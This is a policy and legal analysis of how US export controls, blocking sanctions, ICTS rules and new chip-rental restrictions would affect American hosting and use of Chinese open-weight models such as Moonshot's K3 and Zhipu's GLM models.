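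BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities* (2020) explained that a member of a group needed a licence if the group's work disclosed technology or software subject to the EAR to a listed company, whether the group called itself a standards body or a consortium. Many American firms could not tell in advance what their engineers would say in a meeting, so some told them to keep quiet or stay at home, while Huawei's engineers kept attending. The rule was meant to weaken Huawei, but it was reducing American influence over standards such as 5G. BIS (2020) withdrew the opinion that June and let companies release certain technology to Huawei for standards work. In September 2022 it extended this permission to other listed companies.

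A similar problem arises just before a model release, when developers often share the new model's code with the makers of popular serving software so that the model runs properly on the first day. Americans may receive this code from Zhipu, but if they send back private corrections, they are exporting to a listed company. The permission for standards work would not help, because this work doesn't set a standard. They can avoid the problem by waiting until the model is public and making their corrections in the open, though their software would then take longer to support the model.

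In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux developers, removed about a dozen Russian developers from the project's list of maintainers, the people who review and approve changes to particular parts of the system. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they supplied sufficient documentation. Another senior developer, James Bottomley, later explained that the problem was Treasury sanctions on some of their employers. Nobody could be a maintainer if their company was on the Treasury's sanctions list or belonged to a company that was.

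Huawei's engineers stayed on as Linux maintainers because the Entity List restricts exports to Huawei, while Treasury sanctions restrict almost any dealing with the Russian firms. The sanctions did not remove the Russians' existing code from Linux or stop people in Russia from downloading the system, but the Russian maintainers could no longer take part in a continuing collaboration with Americans. Sanctions on Moonshot would almost certainly, at a minimum, exclude its engineers from this kind of collaboration.

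### What blocking sanctions would add

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers blocking sanctions. These freeze a company's property and bar Americans from paying it, selling to it or providing it with services without OFAC's permission.

If OFAC blocked Moonshot, Americans could no longer subscribe to its app or buy access to its API. Larger inference providers could not sign the agreement they need to sell K3 as a service. Hugging Face would have to close Moonshot's account, since hosting the company's page is a service to it. All this follows from ordinary sanctions practice. It is much less clear whether the company in Ohio, which pays Moonshot nothing, would have to delete its own copy of K3.

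Most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which exempts informational materials. Congress added this exemption, usually called the Berman Amendment after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman, in 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. It bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. In 1994 Congress widened the exemption to cover any format or medium of transmission and added CD-ROMs to the list of examples.

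The company in Ohio could argue that weights on a public website are information in a digital format, and that Congress meant its list of examples to be open-ended. The government would answer that every example on the list is something a person reads, watches or listens to, whereas weights make a computer do things. Under OFAC's rules for Iran, the exemption already does not cover exports of software subject to the EAR. That exclusion would not help the government against K3, because published weights are not subject to the EAR and Americans would be importing them rather than exporting them.

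In the most similar case, courts read the exemption broadly. In 2020 the Trump administration used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the ban, partly because it would have indirectly restricted the videos and other informational materials people shared on the app. Both rulings were preliminary, and they concerned the material that passed through TikTok, not its code. Anyone relying on them to defend K3 would have to show that the model itself is informational material. Congress passed a separate law to ban TikTok in 2024. The exemption does not limit that law, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

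Even if weights qualify for the exemption, OFAC applies it only to works that are complete when the transaction takes place. Under its rules for Iran, an American may import a finished book but may not pay an advance for one the author has yet to write, or help to market it. An American who improves an imported work may not pay its owner royalties on the income from the improvements. If OFAC wrote similar rules for Moonshot, they would protect a download of the existing K3, but not a contract for future versions or payments to Moonshot from a company selling its own fine-tuned version of K3.

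In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies under a different law, which fits the complaint about distillation more closely. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, passed in 2022, allows sanctions on foreign companies that take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The five companies were connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding had founded one of them, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The others were MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and three firms linked to it.

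OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) blocks the companies' property and prohibits all transactions with them "except for the importation of goods". This exception probably does not cover a download, because sanctions laws usually define goods to exclude technical data. The Berman Amendment may still apply, since the 2022 act blocks property through IEEPA. OFAC also gave people time to end their dealings with some of the companies by issuing a general licence, which is a permission open to anyone who meets its terms. OFAC could settle the doubt over K3 by issuing a similar licence to use the weights that Moonshot had already published.

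The case against Ding's company was also stronger than any public case against Moonshot. A jury had convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets in January 2026, although a judge later dismissed the related economic espionage charges. To use the act against distillation, the government would have to treat a model's answers, or something a rival can infer from them, as a trade secret. But a trade secret must be kept secret, and Anthropic sells those answers to its customers. Breaking a provider's terms of use is also not obviously theft of a secret.

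### Tornado Cash and the meaning of property

Blocking sanctions apply only to property in which the blocked party has an interest, but OFAC defines "property" and "interest" very broadly. Property includes copyrights and "contracts of any nature whatsoever", and an interest can be direct or indirect. The government could argue that Moonshot owns the copyright in K3, that the licence is a contract, and that everyone who runs K3 is therefore dealing in Moonshot's property, even if they pay nothing.

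Copyright would be the first difficulty in applying a blacklist to a developer's published models. American copyright law protects only works with a human author. People choose a model's design and training data, but an automatic process produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and American courts have not settled whether anyone can own the copyright in them. The second difficulty is a 2024 ruling on software that nobody controlled.

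Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder more than $455 million. By then its developers had given up the ability to change or remove the main contracts. Six users, including Joseph Van Loon, sued the Treasury. The trial court sided with OFAC, accepting that the organisation behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because it earned fees from some of their use.

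In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because property must be something a person can own, and ownership includes the right to exclude others. Nobody could stop anyone from using the programs, and even the sanctions had not kept the North Koreans out. The court also held that the programs were not contracts in the legal sense, because there was no second party, and not services, because they ran without human effort. It limited the ruling to programs that nobody could alter. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

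Published weights resemble those smart contracts in that Moonshot cannot change or withdraw the copies of K3 that other people hold. But a company in Ohio with a copy on its disk owns that copy and can delete it. A printed novel is a closer comparison, because the reader owns the book while the author still has rights in the text.

What Moonshot retains in K3 depends on the licence, which reserves a right to refuse large hosts. Moonshot can therefore exclude some users, at least on paper, and stands to earn money from others. Zhipu kept almost nothing in GLM-4.5, because the MIT licence lets anyone do nearly anything with the model as long as they reproduce the copyright notice. A court that followed *Van Loon* could reasonably find that Moonshot has an interest in a large host's use of K3, and that Zhipu has none in anyone's use of GLM-4.5. Courts outside Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi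 would not have to follow *Van Loon*.

OFAC's guidance may matter more in practice. When it sanctioned Tornado Cash, GitHub, the main website for sharing source code, took down the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. A month later OFAC explained that Americans could still copy the code, publish it online, teach it and print it in textbooks, as long as they did not carry out a prohibited transaction. GitHub then restored the code. If OFAC took the same view of Moonshot, an American could repost K3's weights on Hugging Face from an account unconnected with the company. But people download weights to run them, and the guidance would leave open whether Americans could do that, because OFAC treated running a Tornado Cash transaction differently from reading the code.

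### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent threshold

Firm-based rules also have to define which related companies they cover. If Moonshot were blocked, it could set up a company in Singapore and have American hosts sign their K3 agreements with that company instead. The Treasury addresses this with its 50 percent rule, which also blocks any company at least half owned by blocked parties, even if it isn't on any list. The rule adds their stakes together, so if two blocked companies own 30% and 25% of a third, the third is blocked.

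The rule also applies down a chain of companies without multiplying the stakes. In the earlier example, blocking the Chinese group would also block the Singapore holding company it mostly owns, and therefore the London software firm, even though the group's indirect stake in the firm was only 36%. The rule depends only on ownership, so it does not block a company just because a blocked minority shareholder runs it in practice.

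The Entity List has traditionally applied to companies by name. According to BIS, a listing covers a company's branches, which are legally part of it, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, sister companies or parent, unless they act as a front. That is why the Zhipu rule names ten companies, and why the November 2026 listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex does not extend to Alibaba itself. Bot Mutiny reports that exporters now need a licence to send Apex anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.

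In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, its own version of the Treasury's rule. Any foreign company owned 50% or more by listed companies, directly or indirectly, would face the same licence requirements as those owners. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that the government's combined screening list was no longer exhaustive, so exporters had to check a customer's ownership as well as look up its name.

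The threshold would still exclude many AI companies, because start-ups tend to have several investors with minority stakes. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, though later funding rounds have presumably reduced that share. Listing Alibaba alone would not extend the restrictions to Moonshot, but listing it together with Moonshot's other large Chinese shareholders might, since the rule adds their stakes together. Even then, Moonshot would face only the Entity List's restrictions, and Americans could keep downloading K3.

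The Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it in November 2025 as part of the truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November, extended it through 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. On 9 November, China's commerce ministry announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American companies suspended for another two months. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), this carried out what the two governments had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks.

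In early December, a new Zhipu subsidiary could still receive ordinary American software without a licence, as long as BIS had not blacklisted it by name and it was not buying on Zhipu's behalf.

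## Can a cloud or inference provider host a restricted developer's open model?

American hosts can and do serve models from a company on the Entity List. On 10 February 2026, just over a year after BIS listed Zhipu, Amazon Web Services (AWS) began selling access to Zhipu's GLM 4.7 through Bedrock, its API service for AI models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) also announced models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba. AWS needs no export licence for this because it sends nothing to Zhipu. Blocking sanctions or a supply-chain rule could restrict such hosting, depending on what the host does with the model and whether that requires dealing with the developer.

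### How much hardware K3 needs

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot's 4-bit format, MXFP4, adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest is presumably because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits.

The weights have to fit in the accelerators' fast memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, and the older B200 has up to 192.

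| Version of K3 | Memory for the weights | B300 chips needed | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per parameter | 2.8 TB | 10 | 15 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 5 | 8 |
| 4-bit version as published | 1.56 TB | 6 | 9 |

These counts cover the weights alone. K3 also needs memory for the text it is processing, which can reach a million tokens per request. Servers usually have eight chips. Eight B300s hold 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 740 gigabytes for that text after the weights are loaded. Eight 192-gigabyte chips hold only about 1.5 terabytes, and Yotta Labs (2026), which sells AI computing, considers that setup unrealistic.

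The 8-bit version would need two B300 servers, but hardly anyone has a reason to use it. According to NVIDIA's page on K3, Moonshot trained the model with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onwards, so 8-bit copies of those weights would take up more memory without adding any information.

Assuming a B300 rents for $5 an hour, an eight-chip server costs about $29,000 a month. The same money would buy about 1.9 billion output tokens at Moonshot's own price. The 64-chip cluster that Moonshot recommends would cost about $234,000 a month, although Northflank, another vendor, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum.

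A large company or a university could therefore run K3 by itself for a modest number of people, but a small business could rarely justify the cost. Analysts cited in *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, also expect few customers to host it themselves. A rule that covered hosts would affect most users of K3, but far fewer users of a small model such as Zhipu's GLM 4.7 Flash, which fits on a good workstation.

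### Five hosting arrangements

The Entity List restricts what people send to a company, and blocking sanctions ban dealings with it. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2019 also lets the Commerce Department prohibit the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of information and communications technology and services (ICTS) that a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction designed, developed or supplied. China is one of the named adversaries. The rules expressly cover hosting applications for consumers to download.

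The department must first find an undue or unacceptable risk, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. As written, "use" could include a company in Ohio that runs K3 for its own staff. But the ICTS powers rest on the same statute as most sanctions, so they have the same exemption for informational materials. Interconnected reports that Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, argues that a plain download might be an exempt transfer of information and that courts might not let the government prohibit it.

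The table applies the three instruments to five ways of hosting a model.

| What the host does | Entity List | Blocking sanctions | ICTS rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the files for download | Does not reach it | End the developer's account; unclear for copies that others post | Could reach it, if weights are not exempt information |
| Rents machines to a customer who runs the model unaided | Does not reach it | Unclear, and hard to enforce | Could reach it on paper, but hard to enforce |
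| Sells answers, with no tie to the developer | Does not reach it | Unclear; depends on whether the developer has an interest in the weights | Could reach it, with the same doubt about information |
| Sells answers and pays the developer | Allows the payment; private code or technical help needs a licence | Reach it | Could reach it, on strong legal ground |
| Passes requests to the developer's own API | Depends on what the requests contain | Reach it | Could reach it, on strong legal ground |

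A repository such as Hugging Face deals with a restricted developer when it gives that developer an account, but anyone else can post the same files. If Moonshot were blocked and Hugging Face closed its page, Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do about copies posted by others, such as a student in Toronto. It would have no clear guidance on whether Moonshot has any property interest in those copies.

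When a customer rents machines and installs the model without help, the cloud provider deals only with the customer. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* reproduces instructions that AWS published for doing this on two of its services for running large models. AWS doesn't need to know who follows them. It might guess from a 1.56-terabyte download and a booking for 64 chips, but to be sure it would have to look inside the customer's machines, and part of what customers pay for is that it doesn't. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a company can also run downloaded weights in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators would have trouble finding out which model it uses.

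Bedrock's sale of GLM 4.7 is the opposite case. AWS chose, installed and advertises the model, so it knows what it is running and could withdraw it in a day. It also owes Zhipu nothing if the model comes under the MIT licence, as GLM-4.5 did. Enforcement would be easy, but the legal connection to Zhipu is minimal. The *AWS Deployment Reference* lists the later GLM 5 among the models that AWS hosts itself, so the Entity List has evidently not deterred AWS from hosting Zhipu's models.

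A host that forwards requests to the developer's API may look to customers like any other host. A marketplace for model access can send one request to an American provider and the next to Moonshot, depending on price and spare capacity. The risks of data collection and remote manipulation depend only on which provider runs the model. The machine's location does not establish who that provider is. According to IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), Moonshot runs part of its international service in AWS data centres, so a prompt could go to a computer that Amazon owns and still reach Moonshot.

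### K3's licence and the deal with Amazon

K3's licence is stricter than K2's, which added to the MIT licence only a requirement that very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI publishes with the weights, keeps a similar requirement and adds the separate agreement for large hosts. Its $20 million threshold counts the revenue of all a group's companies from all their products, so Amazon, which takes in that much about every 15 minutes, far exceeds it.

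Under the licence, a new inference provider with $5 million in revenue doesn't need an agreement, and neither does a company that uses K3 only internally. Anyone who uses K3 through one of Moonshot's "certified inference partners" is also exempt. Three days after the weights appeared, Microsoft's cloud customers could use K3 through Fireworks, an American inference provider, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). If Fireworks is a certified partner, Microsoft may not have needed its own agreement. Sanctions on Moonshot could still end the arrangement by stopping Fireworks from dealing with Moonshot.

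On 26 August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds. Three people familiar with the talks said they were at an early stage. One said the companies still had to agree on the revenue split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms.

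Suppose a software company's coding agents use a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month through a cloud provider. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the company pays $3,000 plus $1,500, or $4,500. A 30% share would give Moonshot $1,350 and leave the host $3,150 to cover its machines and profit. If a host sold $100 million of K3 a year, Moonshot would get up to $30 million, more than a quarter of Zhipu's 2025 revenue.

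The terms on data could matter more than the money. A host can report that a customer used 1.1 billion tokens without revealing anything about the customer's business. But if Moonshot checked the count by inspecting sample prompts, it would see source code and documents that customers had chosen a domestic host to protect. If Moonshot were on the Entity List, the host would need an export licence to send it unpublished code.

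The talks produced at least one deal. On 21 September, TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* reported that Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock and that the rumoured revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, gave the same account minutes later in nearly the same words, so the two reports probably share a source. Both say Moonshot is still working on deals with several foreign clouds, but neither gives Moonshot's percentage or says that Microsoft or Google has signed.

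Amazon went ahead two months after Bessent had threatened Moonshot with sanctions, so it presumably thought the threat was weak or the business worth the risk. It now has a contract and payments that the government could prohibit, or as Interconnected puts it, "With revenue comes regulability." If OFAC blocked Moonshot, Amazon would have to stop paying it and put any money already owed into a blocked account. Unless OFAC gave permission, Amazon would also have to take K3 off Bedrock, because it could no longer carry out its agreement to sell the model.

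The software company in the example could then rent eight B300s from AWS and run the same weights itself. It is unsettled whether sanctions would allow this, for the same reasons that apply to the company in Ohio. The software company's monthly bill would rise from $4,500 to about $29,000, not including staff to keep the system running. Most customers of that size would lose access to K3 if the hosted version were withdrawn.

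Moonshot could try to help its users by reissuing K3 under the MIT licence, so that large hosts would no longer need an agreement with it. It would give up the revenue from those agreements, but sanctions would have cut that off anyway. A cautious host might still refuse the new licence, because accepting it from a blocked company could itself count as dealing with that company.

### Kaspersky and connected vehicles

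Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could use its ICTS powers to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or routing traffic to Chinese APIs. It cites as precedents a ban on a single company and an action covering a category of technology.

In June 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales within a month and updates by the end of September. The ban also covered resale and building the software into other companies' products. The department reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software can see and change almost everything on a computer. It did not need to find that Kaspersky had misused this access. People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty.

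A similar order against Moonshot could bar hosts from selling K3 and application makers from building it into their products. But the case for it would be weaker, because Kaspersky's software stayed in contact with the company and received new instructions from it every day, whereas a copy of K3 on Bedrock has no connection to Moonshot. The reasoning behind the Kaspersky order applies much better to requests routed to Moonshot's API.

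Much of the Kaspersky ban's effect also came from ending updates. Antivirus software that can't detect new viruses soon becomes useless, so customers had a good reason to replace it even though they were allowed to keep it. Even without updates, K3 will answer questions as well next year as it does today, though better models will have appeared by then.

The Commerce Department's connected-vehicles rule of January 2025 covers a category of products, so the department doesn't need to name each company. Starting with model year 2027, the rule bans software linked to China or Russia in the systems that connect passenger cars to outside networks or drive them automatically. It also restricts some hardware from 2030. An American carmaker has to find out who wrote its software and declare that it complies with the rule.

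That rule exempts open-source software, which it defines as software whose complete human-readable source code is available for anyone to study, change and share, unless a company has modified it for private purposes and not shared the result. K3's weights would probably not qualify, because nobody can read them and Moonshot has not published the model's training data. The department could write a broader exemption that included weights, but a rule on Chinese models would then exempt nearly all the models that prompted it.

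The vehicle rule also allows software written before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese- or Russian-linked company maintains or changes it after that date. A similar cut-off would work well for model weights. AWS could keep selling the K3 it already has but could not add Moonshot's next model. Customers would have time to adjust, and the frozen models would fall behind as new ones came out. But the cut-off would not protect against a flaw already in K3.

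Just Security prefers the category approach, in which the government would use its test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict. This has a practical advantage over naming companies because a category would cover a new Chinese developer from its first release. But it would also cover small laboratories that the government has no specific complaint about, and their models would lose American hosts because of where the laboratories are.

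### Making the host responsible

According to Axios, the shelved 2025 executive order would have let companies host Chinese models if they guaranteed security and accepted liability. The White House never published the draft, so it is unclear what counted as a guarantee or as hosting. An executive order cannot create a new right to sue on its own, so the liability would have needed a basis in statute. The ICTS rules might have provided that basis, because they let the Commerce Department allow a transaction on conditions instead of banning it.

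The order would have reversed the current division of responsibility. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Just Security, the models Microsoft does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and the customer is supposed to assess the risks. Microsoft did announce that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but Just Security found no similar public claim from Amazon or Google about any Chinese model.

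Requiring hosts to test and report on models would be reasonable and fairly cheap, since one host's tests could serve thousands of customers. Requiring a guarantee would be much more demanding. A host can put filters around a model, as AWS does on Bedrock for harmful content and hostile prompts, but it can't promise that the weights contain no backdoor, because no known test can rule one out. A host that earns $200,000 a year from a model will probably drop it rather than guarantee it if a single breach could cost a customer $10 million.

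A provider might instead buy insurance and raise its price. It could raise the price a lot and still undercut Anthropic's Fable 5, which Tom's Hardware lists at $50 per million output tokens, against $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But insurers need to know roughly how often a loss will occur, and nobody knows that for backdoors in language models. The largest clouds could carry the risk themselves if they thought it was small, but smaller providers could not, so the order might have left the hosting of Chinese models to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

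Overseas hosts might benefit as well. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who warned against creating so much regulatory risk that the largest clouds stop serving Chinese models, because "this will just drive startups to sketchier providers". His warning is more credible because OpenAI would gain from fewer Chinese models on American clouds. A start-up that moved from Bedrock to an unknown host abroad would still face most of the same dangers, and would also be less sure who could read its prompts.

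The text of the Commerce Department's draft supply-chain rules from summer 2025 is not public either. In August 2026, Axios still listed both the hosting order and supply-chain restrictions among the tools the government could use.

Officials reportedly discussed a narrower option in July 2026, which was to bar American cloud companies from doing business with makers of Chinese open models. This would end Amazon's payments to Moonshot, Moonshot's use of AWS data centres, and its listing on AWS's online marketplace. If the ban covered only dealings with the developer, AWS could keep selling GLM 4.7. Larger hosts could no longer sell K3, because Moonshot's licence requires them to have a deal with Moonshot to sell it.

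### TikTok and GitHub

Congress has already made businesses liable for distributing a foreign company's product. The 2024 TikTok law barred app stores from distributing or updating the app in the United States, and hosting companies from supporting its distribution, unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The businesses, not TikTok's users, faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user who got access through a violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

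The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok v. Garland*. It assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and found that preventing China from collecting data on tens of millions of Americans was a good enough reason for the law. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, but the court did not rely on that argument. It stressed that its ruling was narrow.

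The ruling offers limited support for a ban on hosting K3, because the court accepted data collection as the justification, and domestic hosting largely prevents it. The court's reasoning would apply closely to a law against sending American prompts to Moonshot's API. To defend a ban on Bedrock's copy, the government would have to cite other dangers, such as backdoors, political slant or misuse, and a court might demand better evidence for those. However, a court might also find that serving a model involves less speech than running a video platform, which would help the government.

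The TikTok law would not cover K3, because it applies to apps and websites on which users can see what other users post. Congress would have to write a new law to cover models. The TikTok law's definition of hosting includes file hosting and cloud hosting, and its ban on distribution includes an app's source code. A law with the same wording for models could therefore apply to Hugging Face as well as Bedrock.

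The law also showed that large penalties make hosts cautious. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores just before the law took effect. Two days later, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, but the companies did not restore the app until 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be prosecuted. A provider that hosted K3 among dozens of other models would have much less reason to fight for it.

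In July 2019 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. Developers there lost access to private projects and paid features but kept access to public projects. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, told those affected that they could regain access to a private project by making it public. In January 2021, after about two years of discussions with OFAC, the company got a licence to restore full service to developers in Iran.

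Those sanctions applied to places rather than to a single firm, but a model repository could follow GitHub's approach. Hugging Face could stop providing Moonshot with private storage and paid services while leaving published weights available. GitHub was less careful with Tornado Cash. It removed the project's public code and restored it only after OFAC issued guidance. If OFAC published such guidance on the day it sanctioned a model developer, repositories would be less likely to remove more than the law required.

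### When a rule on the firm removes the model

A ban on dealing with a developer remains a rule about the firm as long as hosts can offer its model without dealing with it. It becomes a rule about the model if it also covers inference providers with no tie to the developer. AWS can offer Zhipu's GLM 4.7 without dealing with Zhipu. The government could forbid every payment, contract and service between the two companies, and Bedrock's customers would probably notice nothing until they wanted a model that Zhipu had not published. To remove GLM 4.7 from Bedrock too, the government would need a rule about the weights and where they came from, since there would be no dealings left to forbid.

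Moonshot chose a licence for K3 that requires large hosts to have an agreement with it before they sell the model, so an order against Moonshot would also take K3 away from most of the businesses that use it. A Chinese developer that had asked for nothing in return for its weights would keep its American hosts under identical sanctions.

A rule that removed GLM 4.7 from Bedrock would not restrict open models in general, because AWS could still sell open-weight models from American developers. Defenders of the rule could fairly argue that a developer's identity is a reason to distrust weights that nobody can fully inspect. But Zhipu would lose no revenue from AWS if Bedrock dropped the model. The burden would fall on AWS and its customers, and anyone who wanted GLM 4.7 for an attack could still download it.

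## What do limits on renting chips to Chinese firms do to open models?

Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best American chips, so some rent time on them in other countries. In November 2026 BIS restricted these rentals. A Singapore company may still download K3 and run it on as many Nvidia chips as it can get, but it now needs a licence to rent a large number of those chips to Moonshot. The rule should therefore affect Moonshot's next model much more than K3.

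### From selling chips to renting them out

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has also applied to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An exporter could ship Nvidia chips to an ordinary Singapore firm without a licence, but would need one for Alibaba's subsidiary there.

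This headquarters test depended on who received the chips, so a Singapore company with no Chinese parent could buy them, install them in a data centre and rent them to Alibaba. BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so the rental seemed to need no licence. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the American government wants to stop companies such as Megaspeed from using this gap. Such companies have bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-east Asia.

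After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that the test did still apply. The guidance let "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator.

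On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a 132-page rule that took effect three days later. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the official term. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to interpret and enforce it.

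The rule requires a licence to ship chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will rent them out in this way, but it still does not treat the renting itself as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely abandoned its earlier position on cloud computing. BIS therefore did not have to wait for the Senate to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*.

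### What counts as significant computing power

The main provision applies to data centres that directly or indirectly provide "a significant volume of computing power to or for" a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including Iran, North Korea and China, which is defined to include Hong Kong.

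This test doesn't rely on a list of named companies, so it covers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba without BIS having to accuse any of them of wrongdoing. But a company that really moves its headquarters out of China may escape it. Manus, the AI agent company that moved to Singapore, would presumably have counted as Singaporean if its move was genuine.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Roughly 200 to 220 of the newer B300s would reach it, so three of the 64-chip clusters Moonshot recommends for K3 would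 fall just under the threshold and four would exceed it.

TPP measures speed rather than total computation, so a developer that can wait may still do a lot below the threshold. If Moonshot trained K3 on about as much text as Kimi K2, the main training run took about 10^25 operations. A cluster of 750 H100s working at a third of its top speed would need about eight months for that, while a cluster ten times as large would need less than four weeks. Developers also run many smaller experiments before the main run, and those would have to wait for the same chips. A Chinese developer limited by the threshold could therefore still train a model like K3 on rented chips, but much more slowly.

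The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. A provider therefore can't avoid the threshold just by spreading the chips over several buildings. This should catch most attempts to split a training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Splitting inference is easier, since each request can go to a separate site. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together.

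### Duties, deadlines and exclusions

The rule's second licence requirement covers all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone will divert chips to China.

| | Computing for Chinese companies | Shipments to the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres in any foreign country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
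| What triggers it | More than 12 million TPP to or for covered companies | Any shipment of covered chips |
| Main exclusion | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with American headquarters or parents, subject to monthly reports |
| Time allowed for existing business | 90 days to get a licence | A conditional 30 days for some shipments already on their way |

The exclusion for American companies applies only to the second requirement. Amazon can bring chips into Singapore without the licence a local company needs, but it appears to need a licence to rent more than the threshold to Moonshot there.

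Data centres, exporters and chip factories must check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A data centre must also watch for changes after it receives its chips. One that starts by serving local banks and later rents several hundred B300s to Alibaba needs a licence for the new use, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The rule also covers American chips in foreign-made servers.

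BIS will decide on licences case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial that applies to Zhipu under the Entity List. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

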